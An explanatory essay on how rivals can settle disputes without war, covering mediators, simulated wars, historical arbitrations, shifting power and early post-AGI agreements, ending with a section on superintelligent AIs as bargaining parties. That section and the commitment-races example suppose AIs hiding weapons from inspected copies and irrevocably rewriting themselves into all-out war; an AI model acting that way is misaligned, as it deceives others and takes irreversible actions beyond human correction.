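- If both report that they are weak, they divide the territory equally.
- If only one reports that it is strong, it gets 57.5 and the other gets 42.5.
- If both report that they are strong, they divide the territory equally three times in eight. Otherwise the arbitrator withdraws and they fight.

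The risk of war in the last case removes a weak country's incentive to lie. With that risk, a weak country averages 47 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong. If two countries that claimed to be strong always got an equal split, a weak country would average 54.5 by lying. The overall chance of war under this plan is 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅝, or 10%.

A go-between without power cannot persuade a strong country to accept 57.5, because that offer would reveal that its opponent is weak, and the strong country could get 60 by fighting. The go-between can instead recommend 60 for the strong country three times in four and an equal split the rest of the time, which also averages 57.5. When a strong country hears a recommendation to split equally, its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, so fighting would get it 50 on average, the same as accepting. The countries therefore have no reason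 to reject any recommendation, and the chance of war is still 10%.

An arena could play this role, since it can keep reports confidential and announce only the division. It would also have to stop without a verdict when its rules require it. Hörner and colleagues argue that a go-between who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. It is easier to bind a program to quit than a diplomat, but rivals who want peace could start the program again. Hörner and colleagues' result also covers only private information about who would win. It doesn't address cases where one side gains by attacking first, or where the odds will change after the settlement.

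### Accepting a simulated war

In online discussions, one participant suggested that rival AIs could simulate a war, or fight a real one over 1% of the universe, and agree in advance to treat the result as binding. This participant thought that sufficiently rational agents would always find some such arrangement, because both would avoid the losses from fighting. Others doubted that the agents could bind themselves to it.

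The earlier example of a disputed territory worth 100 shows why the doubt is serious. The first country has a 70% chance of victory and values war at 50, while the second values it at 10. Before the simulation is run, both prefer it to a war with the same odds. But if the first country loses the simulation and gets nothing, war is still worth 50 to it, and the second country would also rather fight if it lost. A real war often ends because the loser can no longer fight, but a simulated one leaves the loser's army intact.

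A verdict can hold if it leaves the loser better off than war would. Any division that gives the first country more than 50 and less than 90 is better for both sides than war.

| Verdict | First country gets | Second country gets | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and the first wins | 100 | 0 | The second |
| Winner takes all, and the second wins | 0 | 100 | The first |
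| Division in proportion to the odds | 70 | 30 | Neither |
| Simulation with limited stakes, and the first wins | 85 | 15 | Neither |
| Simulation with limited stakes, and the second wins | 55 | 45 | Neither |

The last three verdicts need no enforcement as long as the countries can divide the territory, the odds stay the same and neither gains much by attacking first. If they are fighting over a throne, only the first two verdicts are possible, unless the winner can compensate the loser.

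The countries must also agree on what to simulate. Each has reason to exaggerate its strength and to hide weaknesses that the other could use in a real war. One participant suspected that rivals who know too little about each other to avoid a war might also know too little to agree on an exchange of information. An AI could promise its rival a larger share if the rival proves it has a hidden advantage, but just learning that the advantage exists might help the AI defend against it.

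Dividing things according to military strength also rewards countries for arming. Each country might build weapons to improve its position in the simulation, even if both expect to accept the result. The expense could eventually cause a real war. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if removing a threat costs less than deterring it forever. Leaders also may not share their country's interest in a settlement. Fearon sets aside wars that benefit leaders while soldiers and citizens suffer, but such leaders could reject a verdict that was good for everyone else.

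### What states have done with binding awards

States have sometimes let arbitrators decide a dispute even though nobody could force them to obey. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to attack Union merchant ships. The United States demanded that Britain pay for the damage done by this and other ships, and in 1871 the two countries agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. Britain nearly withdrew when the United States also sought payment for the prolonging of the war, which could have cost Britain far more. The arbitrators set that claim aside. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million, and Britain paid, although the British arbitrator had dissented. Britain could easily afford the award, and paying it did not leave the country open to attack.

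Argentina and Chile agreed in 1971 to arbitrate their dispute over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. The award of 1977 gave Chile three small islands, which could also have strengthened its claims to the surrounding sea. Argentina declared the award void in January 1978 and nearly went to war that December. The two countries then accepted the Pope's mediation, and in 1984 they signed a treaty that left the islands with Chile but limited the accompanying rights at sea, which were Argentina's main concern.

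Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. In the peace agreement, both promised to treat a boundary commission's decision as final and binding. In 2002 the commission placed Badme, the town where the war had begun, in Eritrea. Ethiopia held the town and refused to hand it over, and the commission never managed to mark the border on the ground. Ethiopia announced only in 2018 that it would fully accept the decision.

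Argentina would have had to invade the islands to overturn the award, whereas Ethiopia could defy the commission by leaving its troops where they were. Likewise, an arena's verdict is easier to carry out if it lets each side keep what it holds than if it requires the stronger side to give something up.

In 2007 Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel examined many disputes over territory, rivers and the sea in the Americas and Western Europe, and found that binding decisions by international institutions were especially effective in securing compliance. But states choose which disputes to submit, and they can avoid arbitration when they could not accept losing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in 1996, arguing that states comply with many of them because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

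The average compliance rate can be misleading when states choose which disputes to submit. Suppose they have 80 minor disputes, in which the loser always obeys, and 20 vital ones, in which it obeys a quarter of the time. If they submit all the minor disputes but only four vital ones, losers obey 81 of the 84 verdicts, or 96%. We can infer almost nothing from that rate about how the other 16 vital disputes would have gone. States may also do the opposite, settling their easiest disputes themselves and sending only the difficult ones to arbitration. Either way, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that rivals would obey a verdict that threatened their survival.

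### When power shifts after the verdict

Even a verdict that both sides want to obey today may fail if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose two states share a territory that produces 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of this output, and the winner would get the rest. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on.

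An arena now awards the declining state 60 a year forever and the rising state 40. Both prefer this to fighting today, which would bring them an average of 56 and 24 a year. But from next year the rising state can expect 56 from a war, so it will demand at least that much, leaving the declining state no more than 44. Even if the rising state gives up the entire 100 this year, the declining state does better to attack now if it values next year's income at more than about 79% of this year's.

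Both states may understand each other perfectly in this example. The declining state may not even fear an attack. As Fearon explains, it fears the peace that it will have to accept later. Powell shows that if the states care enough about the future, war follows whenever

Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*),

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction of the territory's value that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is too large. If it destroys only a tenth, the limit is about 11 points. These problems seem to be common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

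The rising state could reassure its rival by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. A verdict that transfers weapons, factories or strategic land might therefore last longer than one that divides only income. But a transfer takes time, and the side that disarms first may be defenceless before the other has done its part. Sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of power, so a state that concedes it may soon have to concede more. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, which make their owner stronger in the next dispute.

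### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

Rivals might avoid some of these difficulties by making a deal while each still has a good chance of coming out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and expect advanced AI to give one of them a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

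With these preferences, a state that has a chance *p* of winning values the race as much as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds this is only 100 units, so both states would much rather take 5,000 each.

| Leader's chance of winning | Guaranteed amount worth as much to the leader | Guaranteed amount worth as much to its rival | Would both accept 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
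| 70% | 631 | 16 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No, the leader wants more |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | No, the leader has no reason to share |

Waiting reduces what the two sides can expect to gain from a deal and makes an equal split harder to reach. The leader will no longer accept half once its chance of winning passes about 92%. Forethought adds that an early deal would probably leave power less concentrated, which is also a reason for outsiders to favour it.

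But the agreement has to hold even once the leader is certain to win, when it would get 10,000 units by breaking the agreement instead of 5,000 by keeping it. When the two sign, each has only 10 units to offer as a bond, and a state about to control everything could take its bond back anyway.

Forethought discusses several ways to keep rivals to such a deal. The rivals could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, provided they can see each other's capabilities and no single violation is decisive. This may require each to remain vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. The rivals could also jointly build a neutral military force run by AI systems, or give AI systems the power to damage their own country if it broke the agreement. Each would have to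 verify that these systems worked as described. Forethought is fairly unsure that any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not".

A deal with an expiry date would require less trust, but the state that was ahead when it expired could then demand better terms. Both states might race to be ahead by then, which could destroy the original deal.

Agreeing early also means agreeing before either side understands what it is giving up. When Russia distributed vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most people quickly sold them for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can promise, perhaps to 10% of their future claims, and letting a later judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. However, a state that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to argue that its own deal qualified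 for cancellation.

An irrevocable commitment leaves no such escape, but it makes an early mistake permanent. *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay, describes two hypothetical AIs that modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than Nash's rule allows as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

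### When the parties are AI systems

Superintelligent AIs, which first prompted the arena proposal, might be able to do some things that states cannot. For example, they might solve much of the private-information problem by letting copies of themselves inspect each other in a secure box. However, inspecting a copy would not reveal weapons that the original had hidden elsewhere and removed from the copy's memory.

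An AI might also be able to commit itself by changing its own program while its rival watched. But DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that their results require. They also doubt that AIs trained by different developers will be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers deliberately coordinate.

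A superintelligent AI also might not act as a single party. A participant in one online discussion suggested that it might consist of several parts with different interests, as a state does. The part that decided whether to obey a verdict could then gain from a war that harmed the others.
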